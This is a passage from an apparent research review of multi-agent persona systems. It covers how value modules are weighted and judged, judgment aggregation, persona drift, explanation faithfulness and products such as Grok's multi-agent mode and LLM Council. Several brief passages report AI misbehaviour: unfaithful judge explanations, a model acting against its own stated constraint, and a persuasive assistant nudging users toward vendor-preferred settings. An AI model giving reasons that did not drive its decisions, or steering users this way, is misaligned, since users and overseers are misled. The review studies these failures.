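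Each experiment ran only once, and the models were older ones that don't reason before answering. They had no assigned personalities and no judge. DeepSeek-V3.2, added later, was also firm in simultaneous debates but didn't follow earlier speakers when the models took turns, so the effect of speaking order depends on the model. A prompt that makes Candour hold its ground and Care listen would probably produce similar differences in influence, though this experiment can't confirm it.

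One remedy is to apply the weights to scores the modules give before any debate. The debate can still improve the wording of the reply, but the modules can't revise their scores if it corrects a factual error. A designer can also measure the effective weights by running the system on, say, 100 requests, removing one module at a time and counting how often the recommendation changes. If it changes 45 times without Candour, 10 times without Care and 5 times without Caution, Candour has about three quarters of the influence, regardless of the weights in the settings file.

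### Whether judges obey numbers in a prompt

Many builders put the weights in the judge's prompt and rely on the judge to apply them. In *Taming Variability* (2025), for example, the prompt gives correctness a weight of 0.60, faithfulness 0.20, completeness 0.15 and clarity 0.05, and the judge returns one overall score. Nobody can tell from that score alone whether the judge used those weights.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested something similar with medical emergencies. They told models how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send a patient to hospital unnecessarily, and checked whether the models' decisions matched. If missing an emergency is r times as bad and the patient needs emergency care with probability p, a consistent decision-maker refers the patient when

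p × r > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + r).

With r = 10, a 9% chance of an emergency is enough, but with r = 0.1 the chance must be above 91%. The researchers used 1,248 versions of medical cases and asked each model for p and for its decision in separate queries. They then worked out which r best explained the model's decisions.

GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely, even with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek V4 models did so only with reasoning turned on. Without it, they and GPT-5-mini barely reacted to large changes in the prompt. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios of 0.1 and 100. When the prompt gave no ratio, the implied ratio varied with the model and the reasoning setting. A judge given no explicit weights therefore still applies implicit ones, and upgrading the judge or changing its settings may alter them.

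This is encouraging for strong models, but the task was simpler than a judge's. The models had to balance two kinds of error, with no drafts to read and no values such as kindness to interpret. The ratios also spanned a factor of 1,000, whereas Candour's weight of 0.40 is only 1.14 times Care's 0.35. The experiment provides no evidence that a judge would treat those two weights differently.

The alternative is to separate judging from arithmetic. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for research assistants, a judge only marks whether a report meets each requirement. A program then adds up the weights of the requirements the report met and divides by the total weight. It applies the weights exactly, and anyone can recalculate the result with different ones. The café adviser could work the same way, with yes-or-no questions such as whether the reply states the expected loss. This also reduces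 the scale problem, because yes-or-no answers don't let one module use a wider range of scores than another, although the designer still decides how many questions each value gets.

*One Model for All* (2026) takes a third approach by training a single model to follow weights for harmlessness and helpfulness. This removes the need for separate value modules, but users no longer get the separate drafts that would show them where the values conflict.

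### Weights that change with the situation

Fixed weights can be too rigid, since caution should probably count for more when a user is about to spend their savings than when they want a name for a café. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, study weights that adapt to the circumstances and find that they can violate the weak Pareto principle. Under this principle, if every module scores reply A above reply B, the system shouldn't rank B above A. A weighted sum obeys the principle as long as each module's weight is positive and the same for both replies, because every term in the sum is then larger for A.

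Szabo and Modgil adjust each theory's weight separately for each option. In their example, a small robot in a burning hospital can save either a supply of insulin that many patients may need or one unconscious person. One theory, act utilitarianism, calculates the consequences of each option. The other calculates only where it has no rule to follow. The robot's limited computing power makes calculations unreliable, so the method cuts a theory's weight to a tenth for any option it has to evaluate by calculation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The second theory has a rule for saving a person but none for saving insulin, so its weight is cut only for the insulin.

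| | Insulin: score | Insulin: weight | Person: score | Person: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Rules first, then calculation | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted sum | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

Both theories rank saving the insulin higher, but the robot saves the person. With the original weights of 0.60 and 0.40 for both options, saving the insulin would have won 2.2 to 1.2. Szabo and Modgil prove that this reversal can happen with a broad class of methods that adjust weights separately for each option. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the total, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault, since the adjusted weights contain information about reliability.

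That defence would be hard to explain to a user who learned that every module had preferred the other reply. The example also depends on comparing one theory's 3 with the other's 1, which raises the problem of the common unit again. If each theory's scores here were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, both theories would give the insulin 1 and the person 0, and no weights could reverse that. With three or more options, the reversal can still occur after rescaling. A simple precaution for a persona system is to let the weights change between requests but use the same weights for all the replies to one request.

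### Who chooses the weights

The vendor, the user and the law may all have a claim to set the weights. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2019), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, imagine a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell the parents and call the police. A "moral council" represents the family, the manufacturer and the legal system. Each party supplies arguments rather than voting, and a program works out which sets of arguments can be accepted together once all the objections are considered. It finds two, one for calling the police and one against.

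To choose between them, the program needs a ranking of the values, and in the example legality ranks first. Even then, the result depends on how the program compares sets of values. One method leads to calling the police, and another leaves the two sets tied. Arguments make the decision easier to explain, but somebody still has to provide the ranking, which Liao and colleagues assume.

A program can also learn the weights from data. Learned rules for combining rubric scores use people's ratings, whereas *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the models' own answers. Several models scored 42,501 dilemmas for moral acceptability under five ethical theories. An algorithm estimated the consensus, gave more influence to models whose scores followed it consistently, and repeated the two steps until the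 results settled. The paper states that it aims for coherence, since most such dilemmas have no correct answer. The method would be a poor fit for value modules, because a designer includes Candour to disagree with the others sometimes, and the algorithm would treat those disagreements as unreliability and give Candour less influence.

Users have the strongest claim to set the weights when only their own lives are affected, but few people know whether they want candour to have a weight of 0.40 or 0.30. Szabo and Modgil suggest finding out through conversation. In their example, an assistant reminds a user that she usually prefers good-value hotels. She replies that the carbon footprint matters more on this trip because she will hardly be in the hotel. The assistant learns both the preference and the reason it applies. This takes longer than filling in a settings page, and a persuasive assistant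 could talk users into the weights its vendor prefers.

The vendor of a commercial product is responsible for harmful replies, so it will probably fix some vetoes and let users adjust the rest. If it offers a slider for candour, it should check that moving the slider changes the advice as well as the tone, because a judge could respond to a higher setting by writing more bluntly and still recommend the same thing.

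## Keeping one consistent voice towards the user

Users expect a single persona to behave like one adviser, even though modules with different values shape every reply. Weights determine how much influence each module has, but they don't guarantee a coherent persona. It may contradict itself within a reply, change its views or manner between messages, or give reasons for its advice that played no part in producing it.

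### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose the modules have to decide whether the café reply should be blunt. All three accept the same rule: bluntness is right if the plan is flawed and the user wants frankness, and wrong otherwise. They apply it as follows:

| Module | Is the plan flawed? | Does the user want frankness? | Should the reply be blunt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
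| Care | Yes | No | No |
| Caution | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Care finds the plan flawed but predicts that the user wants reassurance, while Caution predicts that the user wants frankness but doesn't find enough evidence that the plan is flawed. Each module is consistent, yet majority voting accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A persona that reported all three results would tell the user that the plan is flawed, that the user wants to hear this frankly, and that the persona shouldn't be frank. The weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 don't help, because any two modules still outvote the third.

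*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) calls this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed it in courts, where a majority of judges can find that a contract was valid, and a different majority that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only one judge finds the defendant liable. The paper also describes three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the guard works and they can bear the loss. Each employee doubts a different condition, so a majority accepts each one even though nobody wants to give up the pay rise.

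A program can avoid the contradiction by letting the modules vote only on the premises and drawing the conclusion itself, which makes the café reply blunt. Or it can let them vote only on the conclusion, which makes the reply gentle. But as *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out, the second method always produces an incomplete set of collective judgments, which leaves the persona without reasons for its gentleness. It can't say that the plan is sound, because two modules rated it as flawed, or that the user wants reassurance, because two modules rated that as false.

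Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, show that deciding by premises is always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. If only the answer matters, deciding by premises is usually better, but not always. To see why, suppose that in the café example each module judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, and all judgements are independent. The table gives the chance that the system makes the right choice about bluntness.

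| True situation | Deciding by premises | Deciding by conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed plan, user wants frankness | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one of the two is true | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither is true | 95.3% | 97.7% |

A module votes for bluntness only if it accepts both premises, so voting on the conclusion favours gentle replies. That helps when gentleness is right, but it misses more than half of the cases that call for a blunt warning. If all four combinations of true and false premises are equally common, the two methods are practically tied, at 80.7% and 80.9%. A designer who worries more about missed warnings than about harsh replies should have the modules vote on the premises. Hartmann and Sprenger (2012) also favour this method, because people often want a group to judge the reasons correctly as well as the decision.

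Counting the votes differently doesn't remove the dilemma. If a rule treats all modules alike and all questions alike, its answer to a question can depend only on how many modules say yes. In the café case, "the plan is flawed", "the user wants frankness" and "the reply should not be blunt" each have two supporters, so the rule must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule rejects all three, it has to accept that the reply should be blunt, which implies the two premises it rejected. List and Pettit prove that in any group of two or more, every such rule fails for some set of opinions if the group must take a position on every question and accept whatever follows from its positions.

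A designer therefore has to give something up. One option is to let the persona assert only what a large majority of modules supports. With k connected questions, its assertions stay consistent if each has more than (k − 1)/k of the votes. For the three café questions this means more than two thirds, so all three modules must agree. They don't all agree on any of the questions, so the persona could not answer any of them.

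Another option is to give one decision-maker final authority, which List and Pettit compare with the authority of a company's directors. A selecting judge does this when it returns one module's whole draft, so the reply has that module's consistent opinions. A synthesising judge can reintroduce the contradiction if it adopts the most popular view on each point. The persona's writer should therefore receive a decision and its premises, and leave out any popular opinion that conflicts with them.

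### The same adviser in every message

Even if each reply is consistent, the next one may come from a different adviser. Suppose a selecting judge picks Candour's draft with probability 0.6 and Care's with probability 0.4, independently in every turn. The chance that one module supplies all of the first five replies is

0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵ = 0.078 + 0.010 = 0.088,

or about 9%. Two consecutive replies come from different modules with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so five turns contain almost two changes of adviser on average. Even if the judge picked Candour 90% of the time, the user would hear the same adviser throughout in only 59% of five-turn conversations. A real judge that reads its earlier replies will probably switch less often.

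The advice itself can also become inconsistent. List and Pettit's example is a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier votes limit how it can vote consistently. The café persona might advise keeping half the savings untouched, later recommend a new espresso machine, and then be asked about a lease that the remaining money can't cover.

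If the judge reads a record of past rulings before each decision and must not contradict them, the persona can stay consistent, but its answers will depend on the order of the questions. Suppose the user first asks whether the plan is flawed and then asks whether the persona thinks they want a frank answer. The majority says yes to both, so the persona must be blunt. If the user instead starts by asking whether the reply should be blunt, the majority says no. Once the persona has also called the plan flawed, it must conclude that the user doesn't want a frank answer, although two modules think the user does.

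In *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions*, Christian List proves that groups can't always prevent the order in which they consider questions from affecting their decisions, and that whoever sets this order can influence the outcome. In a chat, the user sets the order, often without meaning to. Recording the reason for each ruling and the facts it relied on would help the judge reopen a ruling when the facts change. If the ruling changes, the persona should say that it has changed its mind and why.

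### Persona drift

A persona can change even if the same module answers every time. A model's gradual movement away from its assigned character during a conversation is called persona drift. *ARCANE* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely reported form of it, in which role-playing models start giving generic replies even though the character description is still in their input.

To measure drift, researchers ask the persona the same questions at different points in a conversation. *SPASM* (2026) uses three questions, about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivation. A program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and computes

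driftₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₀),

where e₀ represents the first answer and eₜ the answer at turn t. The result is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as the meanings diverge. Because sampling also makes answers vary, a designer should ask the opening question several times to see how much distance arises without any drift.

*ContextEcho* (2026) measures drift in real programming sessions, one of which ran to 1,242 turns. The researchers asked the model 25 questions at 12 points, and a judge rated from 0 to 3 how much the answers still sounded like the usual assistant. Average drift varied widely across 23 models, from −0.15 to 0.83 points, so the choice of model may matter as much as anything the designer does later.

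Drift also seems to depend on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a direction in a model's internal activity that separates the ordinary assistant from other characters. In Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, drift was most common in conversations about philosophy and therapy, while coding conversations generally stayed stable. The apparent conflict with *ContextEcho* may arise because that benchmark used much longer sessions and rated the wording of answers instead of internal activity. An adviser's conversations about someone's savings and family are probably closer to therapy than to coding.

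Debate between modules may make drift worse. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites Baltaji and colleagues, who found that telling agents to debate made their personas less stable. It also cites a finding that Llama 2 70B, now an old model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. A designer should test the modules for drift as well as the persona, because the user could hear the same friendly voice for weeks while the Candour module gradually stopped objecting.

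Repeating the instructions doesn't guarantee that a character shows in a model's messages. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) assigned models high or low levels of the Big Five traits and had them debate 100 topics in pairs, repeating the personality prompt before every message. Other models then read each debate and guessed the traits. The table shows how often GPT-4o, as a judge, guessed correctly in debates between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

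| Assigned trait | GPT-4o as debater | GPT-4o-mini as debater |
|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| Low agreeableness | 57.1% | 38.9% |
| High conscientiousness | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Low conscientiousness | 12.8% | 11.0% |

The high scores for conscientiousness are weak evidence that the debaters followed their prompts, because the judge also rated about 88% of the debaters prompted to be careless as conscientious. Either the debaters couldn't write carelessly or the judge couldn't detect it. Low agreeableness was easier to detect, but GPT-4o-mini still sounded agreeable in most debates where its prompt told it not to be. A module like Candour could also lack its assigned character from the first message, and a measure of drift wouldn't detect this because nothing would have changed.

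### What keeps a persona steady

Shared memory gives every module and the judge the same account of the persona and the conversation. Song and colleagues provide indirect evidence on what that memory should contain. They tested how well models could play characters from five books, such as Harry Potter, whose values change during the story. In one condition, the model read an "arc", a record of how one of the character's values, motives or relationships had developed up to that point. In others, it read recent chapter summaries or retrieved passages. All six models scored higher with the arc than with the best alternative, by 2.2 to 8.4 points out of 100.

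A persona should change less than Harry Potter does, and the researchers used the same kind of arc to write the reference answers, which may have favoured the arc in the results. Still, the result suggests that a short record of what the persona values and why it changed its mind may work better than many old messages. For the café, the record might state that the persona supports the ambition, opposes risking the family's savings, and softened its view of the lease after the landlord offered a break clause.

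Training can also help. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that rewarding a model for staying consistent over a whole dialogue preserved the starting persona better than training on examples. The researchers checked each line against both the persona's description and the other lines. A persona that has drifted may still agree with its own recent messages, so a judge that compares a new reply only with those messages would miss slow drift. It should also compare the reply with the original description.

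In a fixed style pass, the persona's model uses the same prompt and examples every time it rewrites a decision. This should hide most changes of tone when the judge moves from Candour to Care, though none of these experiments tested it. The style pass can't fix contradictory advice, and it could weaken "don't sign the lease" to "you may want to think about the lease". The program can guard against this by comparing the recommendation before and after the rewrite.

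### Whether the persona's reasons are the real ones

If the user asks why the persona advised against the café, a model will write a plausible answer whether or not it has seen the modules' drafts. The explanation is faithful only if the reasons it gives influenced the decision. Even a judge's own explanation can be unfaithful, as Claude Opus 4.6's was in the swap test on research designs.

A single model's answer can also contradict its own reasoning. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) describes a model dividing kitchen tasks among workers. It calculated that three tasks would take one worker 7 units of time against a limit of 6, marked the plan unacceptable, and then assigned all three tasks to that worker anyway. In a version with several agents, each agent checked the proposal against the limits it could see, and they rejected invalid plans. This is one hand-picked failure,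 but the check is easy to copy. Before the persona replies, each module could check the final text for conflicts with the facts in its draft.

Deliberation can also lose facts that a good explanation depends on. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) tested multi-agent discussion on everyday moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After the discussion, the system judged 19.2% of them wrongly. Some of these errors would probably have appeared without any discussion, because the single model might not have judged every case correctly a second time. The researchers attribute the errors to facts that were lost during the discussion. The agents could still reach a coherent agreement, so their explanation might sound complete to someone who didn't know what was missing.

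The same paper reports that groups tended to move towards the underlying model's existing preference, even when the agents began with different evidence and views. Their final positions generally matched it 65% to 76% of the time. A persona might therefore tell the café owner that Care's argument about the family decided the advice, when the model would have given the same advice without it.

These experiments didn't directly test a persona's explanations, but a designer can test them. Suppose the persona says it advised against the café because of the rent. The program can change only the rent, to an affordable figure, in the request and in every draft, then run the judge again. If the advice stays the same over several runs, the rent probably wasn't decisive. It could still have been one of several sufficient reasons, so the program should also remove the reasons in pairs.

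An easier safeguard is to write the explanation from a log of the decision instead of asking a model to reconstruct it later. The log would list the premises the modules accepted, the draft the judge selected and any objection it overruled. If the modules voted only on the conclusion, the persona shouldn't invent a shared reason. It could express Caution's and Care's doubts in one voice by saying, "I'm leaning towards a gentler answer, partly because I'm unsure how serious the flaw is and partly because I'm unsure how frank you want me to be."

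### Why good advisers often disagree

A persona that reports every disagreement among its modules will often sound undecided, even when the modules are accurate and independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* compares how quickly the majority becomes reliable with how quickly disagreement becomes likely as advisers are added. With nine independent advisers that are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 90% of cases, and the advisers disagree in 96%.

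The paper's measure, "visible dissent", requires at least two votes on each side, because a lone dissenter can affect people differently from a minority of two or more. By this stricter measure, nine advisers show dissent in 80% of cases, less often than their majority is right. Fourteen is the smallest number of advisers for which visible dissent (95.3%) is more likely than a correct majority (93.8%).

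Whether this crossover ever happens depends on the advisers' accuracy. Write K for the number of advisers, p for each one's chance of being right, and q for 1 − p. The chance of visible dissent is

1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p),

where the two subtracted terms cover the cases with at most one adviser on one side. For large K, by far the likeliest of these cases are that everyone is right or everyone but one is. Their probability shrinks by a factor of roughly p with each added adviser.

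The majority is most likely to fail narrowly, with about half of the advisers wrong. The probability of an even split is C(K, K/2) × (pq)ᴷᐟ², and C(K, K/2) grows roughly like 2ᴷ. The chance of a wrong majority therefore shrinks by a factor of roughly 2√(pq) with each added adviser. Dissent approaches certainty faster than majority accuracy if

p < 2√(pq), so p² < 4pq, so p < 4q, so p < 0.8.

When advisers are 70% accurate, each additional adviser multiplies the chance of near-unanimity by about 0.70 and the chance of a wrong majority by about 0.92, so agreement disappears much faster than error. At 90% accuracy, the factors are 0.90 and 0.60, and disagreement is still common. Twenty such advisers have a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, but they visibly disagree in 61% of cases.

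Three modules can't tie on a yes-or-no question, but if each is right 70% of the time, they still disagree on 63% of such questions. Disagreement alone shouldn't alarm the user, although a close vote is less reliable than a lopsided one.

Real modules share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In a simulation with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy, moderately correlated errors reduced visible dissent from 95% to 63% of cases. All 14 were wrong together about once in 66 questions, compared with once in 20 million if their errors were independent. A persona that said "everything I considered points the same way" would sound as sure in those cases as when the advisers were all right.

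### How much disagreement to show

The persona can give one answer and hide the vote, give one answer and describe the dissent, or present the competing answers. Grok, for example, hides its sub-agents' outputs. For questions with a correct answer, *A latent dimension* suggests testing a single reconciled answer, with a confidence estimate and access to all the verdicts, against displays that put the individual verdicts first. It doesn't test any of these designs on people, but it cites an experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba in which one dissenting AI adviser made people less likely to conform, while wider disagreement confused them.

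*Analytic Abduction* (2026) describes "premature convergence", in which a group settles a question because one member sounds confident and nothing in the procedure checks whether the group as a whole has enough evidence. A single persona can make this worse by hiding dissent, so that the user hears only the confident result.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach in a system for policymakers. One module creates characters who represent the people a policy affects, each with a demographic background and a value system. The characters then debate proposals by fixed rules. They must quote the argument they object to, and a character who doesn't answer an objection concedes it. A program then uses the resulting map of arguments to work out which proposals survive.

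If the characters don't reach agreement, the system reports the disagreement. It gives the reasons for each position and assesses each proposal by several standards, such as the UN Sustainable Development Goals. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report no measurements of whether this leads to better decisions. They warn that the debate carries the underlying models' biases and doesn't replace consulting the public. Running all three of the system's modes takes several minutes, which may be acceptable for a ministry but too slow for a chat user.

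Reporting a disagreement also doesn't settle it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents planning an event that had to include a performance by one community and a period of silence for another's prayers. A summarising agent reported their positions, but no agent had the authority to decide. Over ten rounds, the agents kept moving the times around, and their convergence score stayed at 2 or 3 out of 10. Such a summary would be little help to a user who has to sign or refuse a lease by Friday.

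For a personal adviser, a reasonable compromise is to recommend one course and mention dissent only where it could change what the user does. If Candour and Caution disagree about the café's break-even point, the persona should check the figure before mentioning the dispute. If they agree on the figures but disagree about how much risk a family should bear, more checking won't settle it, and the persona can say, "I'd start with the market stall, but if this is the one chance you'd regret missing, there's a real case for the lease." A warning of serious harm should reach the user even if only one module raises it. *A latent dimension* sets the same condition for reconciled answers.

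## What products and open-source builds deliver, and at what cost

Existing products differ a lot in how much disagreement they show the user. The multi-agent version of Grok gives one answer and hides the agents' discussion, while Microsoft's Model Council shows each model's full report. Neither company describes its models as having personalities. Companies mostly combine several models without giving them personalities, and the builds that do are hobby projects with very small tests.

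### Grok's hidden team

xAI's *Multi Agent*, the documentation for this version of Grok, describes a beta feature for research tasks. Each request starts 4 or 16 agents, which search the web, analyse data and discuss what they find. A leader agent then writes the answer, so it acts as both judge and persona.

By default, the developer receives only the leader's answer and tool calls. On request, xAI includes the other agents' reasoning, searches and drafts in encrypted form, so that a follow-up question can build on them. Because this material is encrypted, the developer can't check whether the leader dropped one agent's warning. The developer also can't remove one agent to measure its effective weight, because the only options are 4 agents and 16.

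In some programming interfaces, developers choose the number of agents through the reasoning-effort setting. "Low" and "medium" start 4 agents, while "high" and "xhigh" start 16. A developer who picks "high" to make one model think longer gets 16 agents instead, and xAI bills for every agent's tokens and tool calls. The agents can use xAI's built-in tools, such as web search, and tools on remote servers, but they can't call functions in the developer's own program.

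Many articles call the four agents Grok, Harper, Benjamin and Lucas. Tech Jacks Solutions, which also uses these names, warns that they come from independent write-ups and that xAI has not confirmed the four roles. xAI's documentation describes agents that specialise in parts of the research, but it doesn't mention names or personalities. On that evidence, the agents divide the work but may not have distinct personalities.

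Claims about accuracy are also hard to verify. According to Verdent, a software vendor's blog, xAI says the agents cut hallucinations, or confident false statements, from about 12% to 4.2%. Verdent notes that nobody had independently verified this figure. It also reports that Grok 4.20 avoided hallucination 78% of the time on a test by the research firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 83% in xAI's internal testing. The Artificial Analysis result implies a 22% hallucination rate, so that test must be measuring something different from the 4.2% figure. To show that using a team of agents causes the improvement, xAI would have to compare the team with a single Grok 4.20 agent allowed the same number of tokens.

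An earlier product, Grok 4 Heavy, ran several agents in parallel in July 2025. It cost $300 a month, ten times as much as ordinary Grok 4, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Elon Musk said its agents chose an answer by "comparing notes" rather than by majority vote. In xAI's own tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of PhD-level questions, Heavy scored 44.4% and ordinary Grok 4 with tools scored 38.6%.

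The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since released newer models, including the one announced in *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026). The documentation still lists only Grok 4.20 for the multi-agent feature, so developers have to choose between a team of older models and a single newer one.

### Councils of models from different vendors

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote LLM Council, a well-known open-source council. VirtusLab quotes him calling it a "fun Saturday hack" that is 99% "vibe coded", meaning that an AI wrote nearly all the code. VentureBeat reports that by default it sends each question to GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The models then review one another's anonymised answers, and Gemini 3 writes the final reply as "chairman". With four models, each question takes nine calls.

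According to Tom's Guide, Karpathy was surprised by how often models ranked another model's answer above their own. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that nine of twenty judges favoured other models' answers, though it doesn't show that the rankings are right.

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its Model Council on 5 February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to AlgeriaTech. CIOL, a technology news site, reports that only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use it at first. Microsoft uses the same name for an experimental mode of its Researcher agent. That mode summarises the reports without choosing or replacing one, so it has no judge in the full sense.

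| System | Modules | Exchange | Judge | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 multi-agent | 4 or 16 agents | Discussion | Leader writes the answer | The leader's answer |
| LLM Council | 4 models | Anonymous ranking | Chairman writes the answer | The answer, with the drafts in tabs |
| Perplexity's Model Council | 3 models | None described | Separate model writes the answer | The answer, with points of agreement and difference |
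| Microsoft's Model Council | GPT and Claude research agents | None described | A summary compares the reports | Both full reports and the summary |

The councils from Perplexity, Microsoft and Karpathy combine models without assigning them personalities. Any differences between the models' answers to the café question come from how the vendors trained them. Three models may all give the gentle answer, since none is assigned to give the blunt one. A developer could add personality prompts to LLM Council, whose code is open, but the ready-made products protect more against one vendor's blind spots than against a one-sided view of the user's values.

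### LLM Council on 100 eye cases

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Karpathy's design by an independent group of doctors and researchers, who adapted his code and gave it 100 written cases of eye disease. They built three councils of four models each: one of the vendors' flagship models, one of fast and cheaper models, and one of open models. Every answer had to include a diagnosis, four alternatives and a management plan. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in any of the councils, compared the answers with reference answers from eye specialists.

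| Council | Correct diagnosis: average member | Correct diagnosis: council | Harmful answers: average member | Harmful answers: council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

All three councils did better than their average member. The fast council also did better than the average flagship model, which suggests that a team of cheaper models can sometimes replace an expensive one. The gains were about the same with a second grader, o4-mini, although it labeled more answers harmful and its labels matched Claude's only moderately well.

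But a buyer who wants a single model would choose a better-than-average one. GPT-5.2 alone gave harmful answers in about 9% of cases, compared with 16% for the fast council it belonged to. Both GPT-5.2 and the larger GPT-5.2 Pro also wrote more complete management plans than their councils. Misaghi and colleagues suspect that weaker members dilute a strong model's answer, and conclude that a council makes most sense for fast or open models. They did not test a single model given nine calls, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation alone.

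Pure omissions, where the answer left out something important, made up 60.4% of the councils' harmful answers but 44.5% of the single models'. This matters for an adviser that has to pass on rare warnings. The researchers suggest that a council may drop findings that only some members mention. But the councils gave far fewer harmful answers overall, so harm from pure omissions still occurred in fewer of their answers, about 9.7% compared with 13.8% for the single models. Answers that included a harmful recommendation fell much further, from about 17.2% to 6.3%.

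Kaushal and Singh (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, reached a much less favourable result. Five small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote drafts for 270 questions with known answers. In the baseline, GPT-4o read the five drafts and selected one. The researchers compared this with three more elaborate methods:

| Method | Who chose the draft | Wins | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
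| Direct selection (baseline) | GPT-4o | 82.5% | 6,400 |
| Anonymous ranking | GPT-4o-mini | 3.2% | 6,323 |
| Scoring against a rubric | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6% | 8,346 |
| Debate between the drafts' defenders | GPT-4o | 13.8% | 15,884 |

The gap is probably exaggerated. GPT-4o also graded the results, so it was often grading a draft it had just picked. Ranking and scoring were further disadvantaged by a weaker judge. The paper describes the wins as pairwise comparisons with the baseline, but they add up to about 100%, as if all four methods had competed in one contest. Claude 3.5 Haiku also graded the results and agreed with 78.1% of the baseline's wins, so GPT-4o's tendency to repeat its own choice can't explain the whole result. The debate used 2.5 times as many tokens as direct selection, a measurement that doesn't depend on the grader.

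### The *MAGI* test with 25 questions

A hobby build by the developer fshiori, also called *MAGI*, has both personalities and a published test. It includes five sets of three perspectives, such as an optimist, a pessimist and a pragmatist for strategy questions. In its simplest mode, three models vote. In critique mode, they look for errors in each other's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds.

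fshiori compared three cheap models (MiMo-v2-pro, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V3.2) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 25 multiple-choice questions.

| System | Correct answers | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 19 (76%) | 128 seconds |
| Three cheap models, vote | 18 (72%) | 1,745 seconds |
| Three cheap models, critique | 22 (88%) | 1,577 seconds |

fshiori presents this as evidence that critique beats a strong single model, but the difference is only three questions. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 96% for critique and from 57% to 89% for Claude, so the two overlap widely.

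Comparing the systems question by question might help, but the published table gives only totals. Even in the case most favourable to critique, it would have answered every question Claude got right plus three more. Critique would win all three by chance one time in eight if each was equally likely to go to either system. The evidence is weaker if the systems disagreed on more questions. A test would need about 160 questions for each system to detect a true difference of 12 points four times out of five.

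The table also shows one error in the Claude run. If that was a failed call that the program marked as wrong, Claude might have answered correctly had the call worked, which would reduce the lead to two questions.

fshiori also didn't report how each cheap model does alone, and more questions wouldn't fix that. If one of them scores 88% by itself, the critique added nothing to it. In Choi and colleagues' debates, agents read one another's answers and revised their own, much as fshiori's models do. The README dismisses their results on the mistaken grounds that the debates asked models to persuade humans, though fshiori's instructions to look for errors may still make a difference.

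The team took more than a minute per question, 12 to 14 times as long as Claude, which took about five seconds. Critique was faster than voting even though it normally needs more calls, so the exact times probably depend on how quickly the vendors' servers responded.

The program estimates how much the models agree by counting the words their answers share. This can fail for advice, because "sign the lease" and "don't sign the lease" share nearly all their words but recommend opposite things. In adaptive mode, the program uses this score to decide whether to hold a debate, so it could skip the debate when the models give opposite advice. A multiple-choice test can easily miss this flaw. fshiori plans to replace the word count with a model that judges agreement.

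In Chao's *MAGI*, the user picks one of eight methods before the models start. For example, the program can average three probabilities, count votes on a yes-or-no question, or have the models review each other's drafts. This avoids relying on software to identify the type of disagreement, but the user has to know which method suits the question.

### How SplitMind-AI loses a character

*SplitMind-AI* is closer to a personality system than any of the councils is. Its developer models a reply as the outcome of a conflict between desire, inhibition, defence, social norms and the persona that integrates them. This design is meant to make debugging easier by showing whether an inner pressure, a safety rule or the persona caused a reply that feels wrong.

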